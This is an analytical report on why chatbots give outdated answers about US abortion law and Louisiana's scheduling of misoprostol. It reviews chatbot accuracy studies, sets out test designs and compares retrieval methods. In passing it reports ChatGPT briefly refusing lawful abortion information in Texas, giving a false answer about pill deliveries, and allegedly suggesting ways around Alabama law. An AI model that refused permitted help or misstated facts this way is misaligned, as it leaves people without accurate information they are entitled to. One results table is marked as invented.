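Evidence of delays comes mostly from individual accounts. Kass and Chernoby (2026) report in *Classifying Mifepristone, Misoprostol, and Methotrexate as Controlled Substances* that staff at one New Orleans hospital took more than two minutes to retrieve misoprostol in drills before the Act took effect. One doctor told the city's health department that it took just under ten minutes during a real hemorrhage. All but one of the obstetrician-gynecologists who answered the department's survey reported delays in care, but the department doesn't say how many answered. These accounts are compatible with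 Suner and colleagues' findings, because a patient who receives the drug late still counts as having received it.

The department also surveyed 128 pharmacies in Orleans and Jefferson parishes by phone. Half had misoprostol in stock (32 of 52 in Orleans and 32 of 76 in Jefferson). Of the 61 that said they had none, 18 had stocked it before. Some pharmacies blamed the new requirements or company policy, while many cited low demand. No survey from before the Act was available for comparison.

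In the survey, 18 pharmacies (14%) had stopped stocking misoprostol, not necessarily all because of the Act. Kass and Chernoby, who oppose the Act, overstate this in their summary, writing that nearly half of surveyed pharmacies "stopped stocking misoprostol".

### The court challenge

A group including doulas, a family doctor, a pharmacist and a pregnant woman sued in state court on October 31, 2024. Five obstetrician-gynecologists and a midwife joined them in January 2025. In *Birthmark Doula Collective v. State of Louisiana*, they argue that the Act discriminates against people whose physical conditions require these drugs. They also argue that the legislature broke constitutional rules that limit a bill to one object and require amendments to be relevant to the bill. They are asking the court for an injunction against enforcement.

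In May 2025, a judge allowed the case to proceed without blocking enforcement of the Act or deciding whether it was constitutional. Kass and Chernoby overstate this pretrial ruling when they describe it as a judicial finding that the reported access problems caused real injury.

*Birthmark v. Louisiana (Louisiana)*, a page by the challengers' lawyers at the Lawyering Project, lists no event after a hearing on May 15, 2025. The city's report described the case as pending in September 2025, and Kass and Chernoby treated the Act as still in effect on April 13, 2026. No later ruling is known, but a chatbot answering in December 2026 should give the April date and check for a newer decision.

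### Bills in other states

In 2025, legislators in Idaho, Indiana, Iowa, Kentucky, Mississippi, Missouri, Oklahoma and Texas introduced similar bills. The New Orleans Health Department counted ten bills and found that none received a committee hearing. The department did not include a second Kentucky bill, HB 316, which Kass and Chernoby list as failed.

More bills followed in 2026, and the table gives their status as of April 13. Several also cover methotrexate, which doctors use to treat ectopic pregnancy, cancer and rheumatoid arthritis.

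| State and bill | Drugs | Proposed schedule | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa, SF 2155 | Mifepristone, misoprostol, methotrexate | III | In committee |
| Kentucky, HB 646 | Mifepristone, misoprostol, methotrexate | IV | Introduced |
| Missouri, HB 2160 | Mifepristone | IV | Read a second time |
| South Carolina, H. 4760 | Mifepristone, misoprostol, methotrexate | IV | Engrossed in February |
| South Carolina, H. 4653 and S. 776 | Mifepristone, misoprostol | IV | In committee |
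| South Carolina, S. 1095 | Mifepristone, misoprostol, methotrexate | IV | Introduced |

Chatbot answers should not treat every other state's bill as a copy of Louisiana's law. Missouri's bill would leave misoprostol unscheduled. In South Carolina, S. 1095 would punish pregnant women for taking the drugs, while H. 4760 would exempt them from prosecution.

Mississippi also considered a bill in 2026 that treated illegal supply of the drugs as trafficking instead of adding them to Schedule IV. That approach resembles the state's ban on supplying abortion medication, which took effect on July 1, 2026.

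The claim that only Louisiana schedules these drugs was correct in April 2026, but it could become outdated if any of these bills passed, so it also needs a date. Texas could also make it outdated, because Kass and Chernoby expect sponsors there to reintroduce their failed bills in the next session.

### Why chatbots can get this wrong

Misoprostol was not a controlled substance anywhere in the United States from its approval in 1988 until October 2024, and decades of medical writing therefore treat it as an ordinary prescription drug. It is still not controlled under federal law, so current national sources can also describe it as uncontrolled.

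Federal law sets a minimum level of control, and states may add their own restrictions (Epstein Becker Green, *Louisiana Becomes First State to Classify Mifepristone and Misoprostol as Controlled Substances*). But state schedules rarely differ this much from the federal ones. In the same 2024 session, Louisiana passed another law that updated its list to match federal changes (Fontenot, 2024, *New Laws from 2024 Regular Session of Louisiana Legislature*). Inferring a drug's status in a state from its federal status will usually give a chatbot the right answer, but not for misoprostol in Louisiana.

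The table shows how the place and date change the accuracy of two opposite answers.

| Place and date | "Misoprostol is not a controlled substance." | "Misoprostol is a Schedule IV controlled substance." |
|---|---|---|
| Louisiana, September 2024 | Correct | Premature, because the Act had passed but was not in effect |
| Louisiana, April 2026 | Stale | Correct |
| Texas, April 2026 | Correct | Wrong, because it gives Louisiana's law |
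| Federal law, April 2026 | Correct | Wrong |

Retrieval may not fix the problem if the system uses only part of a document. Kass and Chernoby's brief is mainly about Louisiana's restrictions, but its section on federal rules describes misoprostol as dispensed "like any other unrestricted prescription medication". A chatbot that retrieved only that passage could give a Louisiana patient the wrong answer and cite a recent source for it.

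### A patient with a miscarriage

Suppose a patient in New Orleans asks: "My doctor prescribed misoprostol for my miscarriage. Can I pick it up at any pharmacy?"

An outdated answer would be: "Yes. Misoprostol isn't a controlled substance, so any pharmacy can fill the prescription as usual."

As of April 2026, she can legally fill the prescription, but Louisiana has treated misoprostol as a controlled substance since October 2024. A correct answer would include both facts, along with suggestions to ask her doctor's office whether the prescription includes the diagnosis and to call the pharmacy to confirm that it has the drug and will dispense it.

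An outdated answer could lead a patient to go to a pharmacy that has no misoprostol, or to arrive with a prescription that lacks the required diagnosis. Doctors told the New Orleans Health Department that some patients waited a week or more for miscarriage treatment while they continued to bleed and cramp. Advice to call the pharmacy first could spare her a wasted trip, though it would not prevent every delay.

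An answer that exaggerated the law could also harm her. If a chatbot told her that Louisiana had banned misoprostol, she might not try to fill a lawful prescription. Pharmacists make similar mistakes. One patient with a prescription for a "missed abortion" reported that the pharmacist refused to fill it "because of Roe v Wade". "Missed abortion" is a medical term for a miscarriage in which the pregnancy has ended but the tissue remains in the uterus. A chatbot could explain the term and suggest that the patient ask the pharmacist to call her doctor.

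### A nurse asking about storage

A nurse at a Louisiana hospital might ask: "Can I keep misoprostol on the unlocked hemorrhage cart?"

An outdated answer would be: "Yes. It isn't a controlled substance, so keep it with the other emergency drugs."

The correct answer is no, because the hospital must store misoprostol securely. The state health department's September 2024 guidance refers hospitals to their own policies for packaging, dispensing and storage, according to the Washington Examiner's *Abortion pills now regulated in Louisiana*. The nurse should therefore ask the hospital pharmacy where staff keep the drug and how to get it in an emergency.

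The Washington Examiner indicates that hospitals may still include misoprostol in their obstetric hemorrhage supplies, so it would go too far to say that the drug can never be on a cart. The Pulitzer Center reported that LCMC, a New Orleans hospital system, considered a locked section on the cart but found it impractical. LCMC instead planned an emergency "override," a setting that generally lets staff take a drug from a locked cabinet before a pharmacist reviews the order.

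Following the outdated answer could breach the hospital's controlled-substance rules. It could also harm a patient if the nurse assumed the drug was already on the cart and didn't request it before a high-risk delivery. Kass and Chernoby note that blood loss in a severe hemorrhage can exceed half a liter a minute, so a patient could lose a liter during a two-minute trip to the cabinet. Other drugs can help in the meantime, but the nurse would be away from the bedside.

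For a nurse in Houston asking the same question, the correct answer would be that controlled-substance law does not require a locked cabinet for misoprostol. The chatbot would need to know which state the hospital is in before answering, even though the question seems to be only about drug storage.

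## What tests of chatbots on abortion law have found

No published test appears to have measured how often chatbots give outdated answers about abortion law. In 2025, a three-state pilot study and an unpublished analysis of all 50 states compared chatbot answers with state law. Both found many errors, but neither sorted them by cause. Judging from the 50-state figures, many of the errors seem to have come from how the questions were asked, though outdated law is a likely explanation for the lowest score, in North Dakota.

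### The three-state pilot

In *Can an LLM tell me if I can legally get an abortion?*, Encarnación and Metaxa tested ChatGPT (GPT-4o) and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on abortion law in three states. Alabama bans abortion, Pennsylvania allows it until 24 weeks with many restrictions, and New Jersey sets no limit.

The researchers wrote six questions based on Reddit posts. Three asked about waiting periods for a D&C, a procedure doctors use for abortions and other purposes. The other three asked about abortion restrictions in general. The researchers put each question to each chatbot three times per state, clearing the history between runs, which gave 108 long answers. They also asked four of the questions in a form that allowed only yes or no, which gave another 72 answers. They graded the answers against state websites and pages from KFF, Guttmacher and the Center for Reproductive Rights.

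| Finding for the long answers | Share |
|---|---|
| Incorrect | 34% of 108 answers |
| Incomplete | 45% of 108 answers |
| Consistent across all three runs | 19% of 36 sets |
| Advised consulting a health or legal professional | 76% of answers |
| Used hedging language | 11% of answers |

Some of these standards were strict. An answer counted as incomplete if it left out any relevant legal detail, so answers about states with more rules did worse. Of the 36 answers about Pennsylvania, 25 were incomplete, compared with only two of those about New Jersey. A set of three answers counted as inconsistent if the cited sources differed, even when the content matched. For one Pennsylvania question, Gemini cited six sources in the first run, none in the second and one in the third. Those citations mean that the pilot did not test memory alone.

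The yes/no results are harder to interpret. Only half of the Pennsylvania answers were correct, but two of the four questions asked about a D&C without mentioning abortion. Encarnación and Metaxa marked both "yes" and "no" as wrong on these questions because they held that nobody could answer them properly without knowing the reason for the procedure. A chatbot that followed the instruction to answer yes or no could therefore be marked wrong on half the questions without making a mistake about the law.

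New Jersey had the most incorrect long answers. In one, ChatGPT claimed that the state requires a 24-hour waiting period before an elective abortion. New Jersey has no such rule, and nothing in the study suggests that it once did, so the answer does not meet the definition of a stale answer. ChatGPT may have taken the rule from another state's law or made it up. Neighboring Pennsylvania has a 24-hour wait, which legislators there have proposed ending, according to Abortion, Every Day's *Is ChatGPT Anti-Abortion?* (2025), but other states have one too.

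### The 50-state analysis

Encarnación and Metaxa planned to extend their work to all 50 states. A draft analysis with data from March and April 2025 fits that plan, but its authorship is unconfirmed and no published version is known, so it should carry less weight than a finished paper.

The draft covers 25,200 results from OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini, each based on three runs of the same question. The models had to answer yes or no, with web search on for half of the results. About two-thirds of the questions were about pregnancies after sexual assault, and most of the rest were about how many weeks into pregnancy abortion is legal. With search on, 73.5% of the individual answers matched the answer key.

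The models were most accurate where the law was simplest, scoring 94% on states with no limit, 61% on states with total bans and 52% on states with six-week limits. They scored poorly on three states whose law had been in dispute, as the next table shows. The table's percentages combine answers with and without search.

| State | GPT | Gemini | Law in March and April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Dakota | 11% | 48% | Legal until viability, because a judge had struck down the ban in September 2024 |
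| Wisconsin | 24% | 53% | Legal, with a case about an old statute before the state supreme court |
| Missouri | 46% | 53% | Legal until viability, under the amendment that took effect in December 2024 |

In the draft, accuracy did not differ significantly between states that voted on abortion in 2024 and other states. This comparison is a poor test for outdated answers because the 2024 votes changed the limit in only two states, Arizona and Missouri. In Colorado, Maryland and New York, where the limit stayed the same, both models scored at least 90%, while in Arizona they scored 57% and 60%. Averaging all these states would hide an effect confined to two of them. The draft also omits Nevada from its list of states that voted.

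Search made little difference overall. The last row below weights each type of question by its number of answers.

| Question type | Search on | Search off | Change with search, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion after sexual assault | 71.3% | 69.4% | +2.0 |
| Weeks of pregnancy | 77.2% | 77.0% | +0.2 |
| Telehealth | 65.5% | 82.5% | −17.0 |
| Travel | 95.8% | 100% | −4.2 |
| All four | 73.5% | 72.5% | +1.0 |

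The large drop for telehealth comes from only 600 of the 37,200 answers in each setting, and those 600 appear to repeat two wordings across 50 states. The drop is weak evidence that search makes telehealth answers worse in general, but it is a reason to test telehealth questions more thoroughly.

The draft is also inconsistent. Its text lists Vermont as the state with the highest accuracy, but its table by model shows higher accuracy for Colorado than Vermont with both GPT and Gemini. Accuracy for states with no limit is 96% in one place and 94% in another. Some of these discrepancies may arise because some figures count individual answers and others count the majority of three runs. The draft identifies the models only by company and family, so their training cutoffs are unknown.

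### Were the low scores due to old law?

The models tended strongly to answer "yes", doing so for 78% of the questions where "yes" meant that an abortion was allowed and 69% of those where it meant that one was not allowed.

The two groups were nearly equal in size, at 19,200 and 18,000 answers. If they covered the same situations in opposite forms, a model that answered "yes" to both forms would be wrong once, whatever the law was. With "yes" rates of 78% and 69%, at least 47% of the pairs (78 + 69 − 100) would contain two yeses. These contradictions would make at least 23% of all answers wrong, which is most of the total error rate of 26.5%.

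A model that contradicted itself every time would score 50% in every state. Gemini scored between 46% and 54% in all 12 states with total bans. Missouri's scores are also near 50%, so they are weak evidence of outdated answers, even though the state's ban had ended only a few months earlier.

A score far below 50% needs a different explanation, because the model must often have been wrong on both forms of a question. GPT's 11% in North Dakota is the clearest case. Outdated information fits this result well, since the state's ban was in force until September 2024 and a model that still treated it as law would get most of these questions wrong in either form. However, the draft doesn't list the answers for each state, and without the model's training cutoff date nobody can tell whether its training data included the September ruling. Many of the same answers would be correct now, because the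 ban returned in November 2025.

Wisconsin's 24% looks similar but may have a different cause. Under the state supreme court's July 2025 interpretation of the old statute, "Wisconsin bans abortion" was a misinterpretation and may never have been correct since *Dobbs*.

Rape exceptions may also explain some low scores. Of the 12 states with total bans, Idaho, Indiana, Mississippi and West Virginia allowed some abortions after rape. GPT averaged 54% in these four states and 79% in the other eight. West Virginia had GPT's third-lowest score, 36%, although its ban dates from 2022. A rape exception may apply only up to a certain week or require a police report, so a bare "yes" or "no" can be wrong for some rape victims. Gemini showed no such pattern, averaging about 50% in both groups.

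Making a model pick from fixed options can also change its answer. *CIVICS* (2024), a study of how language models respond to statements about contested values, cites earlier work in which models sometimes gave contrary answers on political topics when they had to pick an option instead of writing freely. The pilot's long answers and the 50-state draft can't show how large this effect was for abortion law, because the pilot was small and the draft's scores cover only yes/no answers.

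The models scored 38% for California on questions about abortion after sexual assault. Neither outdated law nor exceptions to a ban easily explains this score, because the state has long allowed abortion until viability. The draft suggests that gaps in insurance coverage confused the models, but those gaps affect who pays for an abortion, not whether it is legal. A fault in the questions or the answer key is at least as plausible an explanation.

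### ChatGPT and Texas's HB 7

ChatGPT's answers about Texas changed twice within a few weeks in late 2025, around the time a new law, HB 7, took effect. *FAQs About Abortion in Texas* (Dallas Observer, 2025) gives the date as December 4. The law lets private citizens sue people who make, distribute or supply abortion pills. A successful plaintiff can receive $100,000, but one unrelated to the fetus keeps only $10,000 and chooses a charity to receive the rest. The pregnant woman cannot be sued, according to the advocacy group TFN.

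Mashable's *Abortion resources, and sometimes misinformation, proliferate on ChatGPT* (2025) reported that, for a short period in early December, ChatGPT refused to "help you plan or facilitate an abortion" when people asked how to get one in Texas. It also called access there "risky" and "uncertain", and did not give a clear answer about getting pills by mail. Abortion-rights advocates who had been monitoring ChatGPT said it had not given such curt answers a month before. A few days later, it again offered legal context, options and resources, a change Mashable verified.

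The cause of the change is unknown. Mashable suggested three possibilities: ChatGPT gave more weight to news about HB 7 than to shield laws, OpenAI's safety rules handled the new law crudely, or the change was a fluke. OpenAI did not comment before publication. The timing fits the first two explanations, but a few recorded conversations cannot rule out the third. The abortion-pill group Plan C has found that ChatGPT gives users different information depending on whether they are logged in, so two testers may get different answers on the same day.

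None of the reported answers was clearly outdated. A refusal contains no claim about the law, so it cannot be out of date. Calling the situation uncertain was reasonable because the law was new and aimed at providers protected by other states' shield laws. If ChatGPT had overlooked the shield laws, its answer would have been incomplete, since those laws affect whether a provider will send pills.

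In one reported exchange, a user asked ChatGPT to check whether anyone had reported receiving pills in the past 30 days, and it incorrectly answered that nobody had. Pills had been reaching Texas in large numbers. KFF's *Texas Governor Signs Bill to Stop the Mailing of Medication Abortion to Texans* (2025) puts telehealth abortions there at almost 4,000 in December 2024. *Plaintiffs Motion for Leave to File Second Amended Complaint* (2026), a filing in a Texas case, alleges that one provider repeatedly mailed pills into the state after HB 7 took effect on December 4, 2025.

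People are now using HB 7 in court. *Texas woman sues anti-abortion group for ordering abortion pill* (Draeger-Mazer, 2026) reported on October 13 that a woman had sued Students for Life, which opposes abortion, over pills it allegedly ordered online. A chatbot answer in December 2026 that treats HB 7 as a future law would be a year out of date.

In Students for Life's *ChatGPT is aiding abortion vendors* (2026), a writer says that ChatGPT, when asked how to get an abortion in Alabama, suggested ways around state law, including a private email account and a different mailing address. If/When/How, a legal organization that supports abortion rights, objects to omissions. When it and two partner groups asked Gemini about a state with a ban, Gemini did not mention that people there can still get pills by mail. Both complaints are about how much help a chatbot should give, and neither comes from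 a systematic test of whether chatbots state the law correctly.

### Tests of newer models

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash are now several generations old, and there is no known published test of 2026 models on state abortion law. According to Abortion, Every Day's *Our Anti-Abortion, AI Dystopia* (2026), openDemocracy tested four newer chatbots in Britain, Germany and Italy in July 2026, but examined which organizations they presented as sources. Campaign for Accountability's *AI Abortion Pill Reversal Report* (2025) examined hotline referrals.

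The closest recent evidence is about Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. Feng (2026), in *Right Number, Wrong State?*, asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol for the income limits for pregnant women, infants and parents in every state and Washington, D.C. The models could not search and had little or no time to reason. They gave the correct limit in 48% to 68% of answers for pregnant women and infants, but in only 21% to 28% for parents.

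Feng asked each question twice and recorded the errors that appeared both times. For the parent limits, Claude gave a state's own earlier figure both times in 12 of the 51 places, and GPT did so in 13. These limits start as dollar amounts, so as percentages of the poverty line they change every year. The errors show that current models can still give outdated answers about state policy when they work from memory. They do not show how often this happens with abortion law, which changes less regularly and receives far more news coverage.

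The study also shows how easily a tester can mistake an outdated answer for another state's figure. Claude gave Oklahoma's parent limit as 41% of the poverty line, which is Iowa's current figure but was also Oklahoma's in 2018. When Feng counted every wrong answer that matched another state's limit, Claude appeared to have used another state's number 37 times and GPT 47 times. When Feng first excluded answers that matched the state's own figures back to 2018, the counts fell to 10 for Claude and 25 for GPT.

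Abortion limits, such as Wyoming's former six-week limit, would cause even more confusion because states have set so few different ones. A tester needs each state's full legal history, and even then some answers will remain ambiguous.

### A test that would isolate staleness

A better test would compare a model's answers about legal changes made before its effective cutoff with its answers about changes made after it. The model could have learned about the earlier changes from its training data but could learn about the later ones only through search.

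Suppose that a tester measures a model's effective cutoff as June 30, 2025, and runs the test in December 2026. The questions might include these:

| Question | Former answer | Correct answer | Date of change | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How far into pregnancy is abortion legal in Missouri? | Medical emergencies only | Viability | December 5, 2024 | Before the cutoff |
| Can Missouri clinics provide abortion pills? | No | Yes | June 2026 | After the cutoff |
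| Is misoprostol a controlled substance in Louisiana? | No | Yes, as last confirmed in April 2026 | October 1, 2024 | Before the cutoff |
| How far into pregnancy is abortion legal in North Dakota? | Viability | Banned, with exceptions | November 21, 2025 | After the cutoff |
| Does New Jersey require a 24-hour wait? | No | No | No change | Control |

The two Missouri questions are useful together because they concern the same state. An outdated model can be right about North Dakota by accident, so the tester should also ask it which ruling or statute its answer relies on. The control questions measure errors that don't come from outdated law.

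*Evaluating Biases in Context-Dependent Health Questions* (2024) reports that an AI system, when asked "Is abortion still legal?", answered that it was still legal in the United States. That may reflect the law before *Dobbs*, but abortion also remained legal in many states afterward, so it is unclear whether the answer was outdated. Every test question should therefore name the state and the date for which the answer should be correct.

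Tests should ask open-ended questions and let models say that they are unsure. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026), a test on Saudi and European data protection law, always offered an "unsure" option so that no model had to guess. It also scored citations of a repealed article separately from other errors. A test on abortion law could do the same by sorting answers into five categories: current law, the state's former law, another state's law, any other error, and no answer.

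The tester should then ask the model every question with search off and with search on, in new sessions, and record whether the model searched. The results below are invented to show how to read the outcome. Each figure is the share of answers that gave the state's former law.

| When the law changed | Search off | Search on |
|---|---|---|
| Before the cutoff | 15% | 10% |
| After the cutoff | 60% | 25% |
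| Difference | 45 points | 15 points |

With search off, the 45-point difference estimates how many stale answers result from the cutoff itself. The 15% rate of stale answers for earlier changes would include cases where old text outweighed new text in the training data. With search on, the difference falls to 15 points, so search would have removed two-thirds of the effect.

Sample size would be the main practical limit, because few abortion rules change after a given model's training cutoff and stay changed. With 20 such questions and a true rate of 50%, the margin of error would be about 22 percentage points either way. Asking each question many times would not help much, because a model that has learned an old rule will tend to repeat it. Testers could add questions about other areas of state law that change often, but the test would then no longer measure abortion law alone.

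## Looking up the law before answering

A chatbot that looks up the law does not need to have learned the latest change in training. For the lookup to produce a correct answer, four premises have to hold:

- The model recognizes that it should search.
- The search finds current law.
- The text it finds states what is in effect.
- The model follows that text over its memory.

As an illustration, if each of the four premises held 90% of the time when the earlier ones held, all four would hold about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). Recent studies have measured parts of the process, though mostly on subjects other than abortion law.

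### Recognizing the need to search

Models usually search when the wording of a question makes the need obvious. *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) tested two OpenAI and two Anthropic models on 288 questions whose answers had changed after the models' training cutoffs, such as who currently runs a company. The models searched on 87.5% to 93.9% of the questions.

*BlindToChange* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) tested requests that give no such cue. Gemini 3.1 Pro found that the Bayeux Tapestry Museum was closed until October 2027 when asked whether it was open, but when asked for a five-day itinerary in Normandy, the model recommended the museum without checking.

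Their benchmark pairs questions in the same way, using public figures who recently died or left office. A direct question asks whether the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who died in March 2026, is alive. The indirect one asks for veteran British computer scientists who could write a foreword. The researchers kept an indirect question only if the model named the person every time with search off. If the model then left out the name with search on, it had probably learned of the change.

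At high reasoning effort, nearly every setup answered at least 96.5% of the direct questions about deaths correctly. With the models' own search tools, median accuracy was lower on the indirect questions than on the direct ones, by 27.5 percentage points at high effort and 40.5 at low effort. For people who had left office, the drops were smaller, at 15.0 points at high effort and 18.7 at low effort, perhaps because models treat officeholders as likely to change.

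Most of the failures on questions about deaths occurred because the models never searched. At low effort, GPT-5.4 ran no search on 58.5% of the indirect questions about deaths. At high effort, it searched on 97.5% of them and outperformed every other model.

"Is abortion legal in Wisconsin?" resembles the direct questions, while "I'm nine weeks pregnant in Milwaukee and only have Friday off, so help me plan the appointment" resembles the itinerary. A good plan depends on Wisconsin's 24-hour waiting period, which Planned Parenthood is challenging in court (van Wagtendonk, 2026, *As Wisconsin Supreme Court starts new term, Planned Parenthood challenges abortion restrictions*). The user hasn't mentioned the waiting period, so the model has to account for it without being asked. Phukan and colleagues did not test legal questions, but a company could avoid much of this problem by making its chatbot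 look up abortion law whenever it might affect the answer.

### Finding current law

Kale's models answered only 61% to 71% of the 288 questions correctly, even though they usually searched. Most failures came from poorly worded searches and poorly chosen sources. Kale allowed each model two searches per question, but the second rarely helped if the first had gone badly. A separate system built on Google Search scored 85% to 91% on the same questions, so the current answers were generally available online.

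Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, mainly blame how models use the evidence they retrieve. Leading models often retrieved the evidence they needed and still answered incorrectly. To locate the failure, the researchers reran each question with only the correct evidence, then with the other retrieved pages added. If a model succeeded the first time and failed the second, the extra pages had distracted it.

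The two studies probably disagree because their questions differ. Kale asked for single facts, while Hu and colleagues used questions that often required several steps. The best model, GPT-5.4, scored 70% on those questions. Some abortion questions ask for one fact, such as a state's week limit, while others, such as whether a doctor may mail pills, depend on several rules. In the 50-state draft analysis, accuracy on telehealth questions was lower with search on than with it off.

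Hu and colleagues also warn against simply picking the newest document. In two earlier benchmarks, a model could succeed that way because nearly all the misleading documents were older than the correct one. They built a harder test that includes newer pages on a slightly different question, such as one about the United States when the user asked about the world. There are many such pages on abortion law. A December 2026 article on the FDA's telehealth rules would be newer than most pages on Wisconsin's telehealth restrictions, but a Wisconsin patient could not learn from it what her state allows.

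### An old list and a revised brief

A search for Wisconsin's abortion law could return *A Year After the Supreme Court Overturned Roe v. Wade*, a report from the Center for American Progress, a liberal policy institute. The report lists Wisconsin among 14 states with near-total bans in effect "as of publication". That sentence gives no date, though the report's title and contents place it in mid-2023. A chatbot that extracts only that sentence would get the words "in effect" without the year.

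In July 2025, the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that later legislation had "impliedly repealed" the 1849 law behind that listing, as MS NOW's *Wisconsin Supreme Court's liberal majority backs abortion rights in the state* reports.

The rest of the list makes the page look reliable. Twelve of its 14 states also had bans at all stages in Guttmacher's November 2026 table. Missouri and Wisconsin no longer belonged on it, and Indiana was missing. A system that checked a few states against another source would probably find no error.

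A page's date can also mislead. KFF's brief on the mifepristone litigation is marked "Published: May 6, 2026", but KFF revised it on May 14. The brief opens with the Supreme Court's order of May 14, ends with an outdated account of the case, and includes a table headed "as of May 4".

Rejecting pages published before May 14 would discard a brief that opens with the right answer, while filtering by revision date would keep the brief, including its outdated ending. Many retrieval systems split pages into short passages, so a model might receive only that ending, labeled with the revision date. The system therefore has to date each claim as well as the page.

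### The German statute study

The best evidence for controlling dates comes from German law. Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, tested models on 312 questions whose answers depend on which version of a statute applies. They covered six statutes on subjects such as tenancy, tax and criminal procedure, and used an unofficial database that records when each version was in force. Gemini 3 Pro drafted 697 questions with answers, and a lawyer and two senior law students accepted 312.

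Of these, 115 concern amendments made after November 1, 2024, which is later than the training data of the two models tested on them. In one, a tenant emails an objection to an eviction notice in February 2025. The objection is valid because an amendment that took effect on January 1, 2025, removed the need for a handwritten signature. A model trained only on the earlier text will answer that the objection is invalid.

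The other 197 questions require older law, and 84 of them involve several provisions. In one, police order a blood test in March 2017 without asking an available judge. The order was unlawful, although an amendment that August would have allowed it.

Prior and colleagues compared four settings. In the first, the model answered from memory. In the second, it had web search. The other two used date-filtered retrieval, which works as follows:

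1. A text-matching rule extracts the date of the events from the question.
2. The system removes every version of a provision that was not valid on that date.
3. The model identifies which statute applies, such as the Civil Code.
4. The system selects provisions from that statute. In one setting it finds the six passages closest in meaning to the question and retrieves the full provisions they belong to. In the other, the model picks provisions from the statute's table of contents.
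5. The model receives the full text of those provisions and writes its answer.

For the tenant's question, step 2 removes the version that required a signature, so the model never receives the wrong version and cannot choose it.

A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored the answers. A legal expert who independently scored 192 of them largely agreed with it. The table shows the share of the 115 post-cutoff questions on which each model got full marks for the outcome and for applying the right version of the law.

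| Model and setting | Correct outcome | Correct version | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, memory only | 40% | 14% | 0 |
| GPT-5.1, web search | 47% | 17% | 0 |
| GPT-5.1, date filter and table of contents | 83% | 73% | 2 |
| GPT-5.1, date filter and closest passages | 83% | 75% | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, memory only | 24% | 5% | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, web search | 63% | 56% | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, date filter and table of contents | 83% | 71% | 2 |
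| Claude Sonnet 3.7, date filter and closest passages | 87% | 70% | 0 |

The outcome scores overstate the models' ability, because many questions have a yes-or-no answer that a model can guess. With web search, GPT-5.1 reached the right outcome on 47% of questions but earned full marks for applying the right version of the law on only 17%. It therefore reached the right outcome without full marks for the version on at least 30% of questions. Even with the date filter, only about half of the answers earned full marks for legal reasoning.

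The instructions may partly explain Claude's 22 refusals. Prior and colleagues told the models to rely only on the legal texts provided and to refuse if the information was insufficient, but gave them no texts in the memory-only setting. Excluding the refusals raises Claude's memory-only score to just about 30%.

Web search barely helped GPT-5.1. The models could search but didn't have to, and the study doesn't report how often they did, so GPT-5.1 may have searched too little or found the old text of the law.

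Newer models answered the questions about older law. The table gives the share of correct outcomes.

| Model and number of provisions | Memory only | Web search | Date filter and table of contents | Date filter and closest passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one | 50% | 47% | 73% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2, several | 43% | 39% | 62% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, one | 35% | 64% | 81% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, several | 26% | 64% | 79% | 74% |
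| DeepSeek v3.2, one | 37% | 40% | 44% | 50% |
| DeepSeek v3.2, several | 27% | 30% | 45% | 39% |

Web search slightly lowered GPT-5.2's scores. With web search, the models did much better on events after October 2014 than on earlier ones, which suggests that search engines favor current text. Searching the open web may therefore do little to correct models that tend to apply new law when answering from memory, as in the Chinese Civil Code study.

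The date filter led GPT-5.2 to refuse between 11 and 20 questions in each filtered setting, compared with none when it searched the web. DeepSeek gained much less from the filter than the other two models, so supplying the right version of the law was not always enough.

All five models are now old (Claude Sonnet 3.7 came out in February 2025 and GPT-5.1 that November), so newer models may do better with ordinary search. The comparison may also favor the filtered systems, because the questions came from versioned statutes like those the systems searched. To test the filter, Prior and colleagues removed it for some questions. They report a substantial drop in accuracy but don't give the figure.

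### What a statute database leaves out

Date filtering works when the printed statute is the law in force. For abortion law in the United States, the two often differ because injunctions and stays change what a state can enforce without changing the statute's text.

For example, *US court lifts ruling requiring Idaho to allow some abortions* (Wiessner, 2026) reports that on October 30, 2026, an appeals court paused the August ruling that had protected abortions needed for a patient's health. The pause probably explains why Guttmacher's November table shows no health exception for Idaho. A statute database would have returned the same text of Idaho's ban before the ruling, after it and after the pause.

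Wyoming's legislature passed the country's first explicit ban on abortion pills in 2023, effective July 1. The Center for American Progress report still lists that date. But a judge blocked the state's bans while a lawsuit proceeded, and the state supreme court struck down the pill ban 4 to 1 in January 2026, according to The Independent's *Abortion stays legal in Wyoming as its top court strikes down laws*. A database that recorded only the ban's text and start date would have listed it as valid throughout the case.

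A better database would track court orders as well. Let a be the date a law takes effect and b the date it expires or the legislature repeals it. The law is in effect on date t when both of these conditions hold:

- a ≤ t < b
- No court order that blocks the law is in force on date t.

In the invented state of Franklin, a twelve-week limit stayed in the code for 275 days after its start date, but court orders blocked it for 98 of them. A filter that ignored the second condition and checked only the text would have given the wrong limit on more than a third of those days.

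The second condition is harder to automate. A legislature publishes its statutes in one place, but many courts issue orders, and each order has its own scope. An order may protect only the clinics that sued, or block a waiting period while leaving the law's other rules in place. Prior and colleagues leave open whether their results apply to countries such as the United States, where court decisions also make law.

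### Surveys of all 50 states

Lawyers often need to know how every state treats the same issue, and the companies behind Westlaw and Lexis sell AI tools for this. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) tested those tools and STARA, a research system that some of the study's authors helped build. They asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance and took the answer key from a survey by lawyers at the U.S. Department of Labor.

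In the table, precision is the share of a system's "yes" answers that matched the key. Recall is the share of the key's "yes" answers that the system found.

| System | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" to every question | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| Best ordinary retrieval system from an earlier study | 66% | 57% | 81% |
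| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% |

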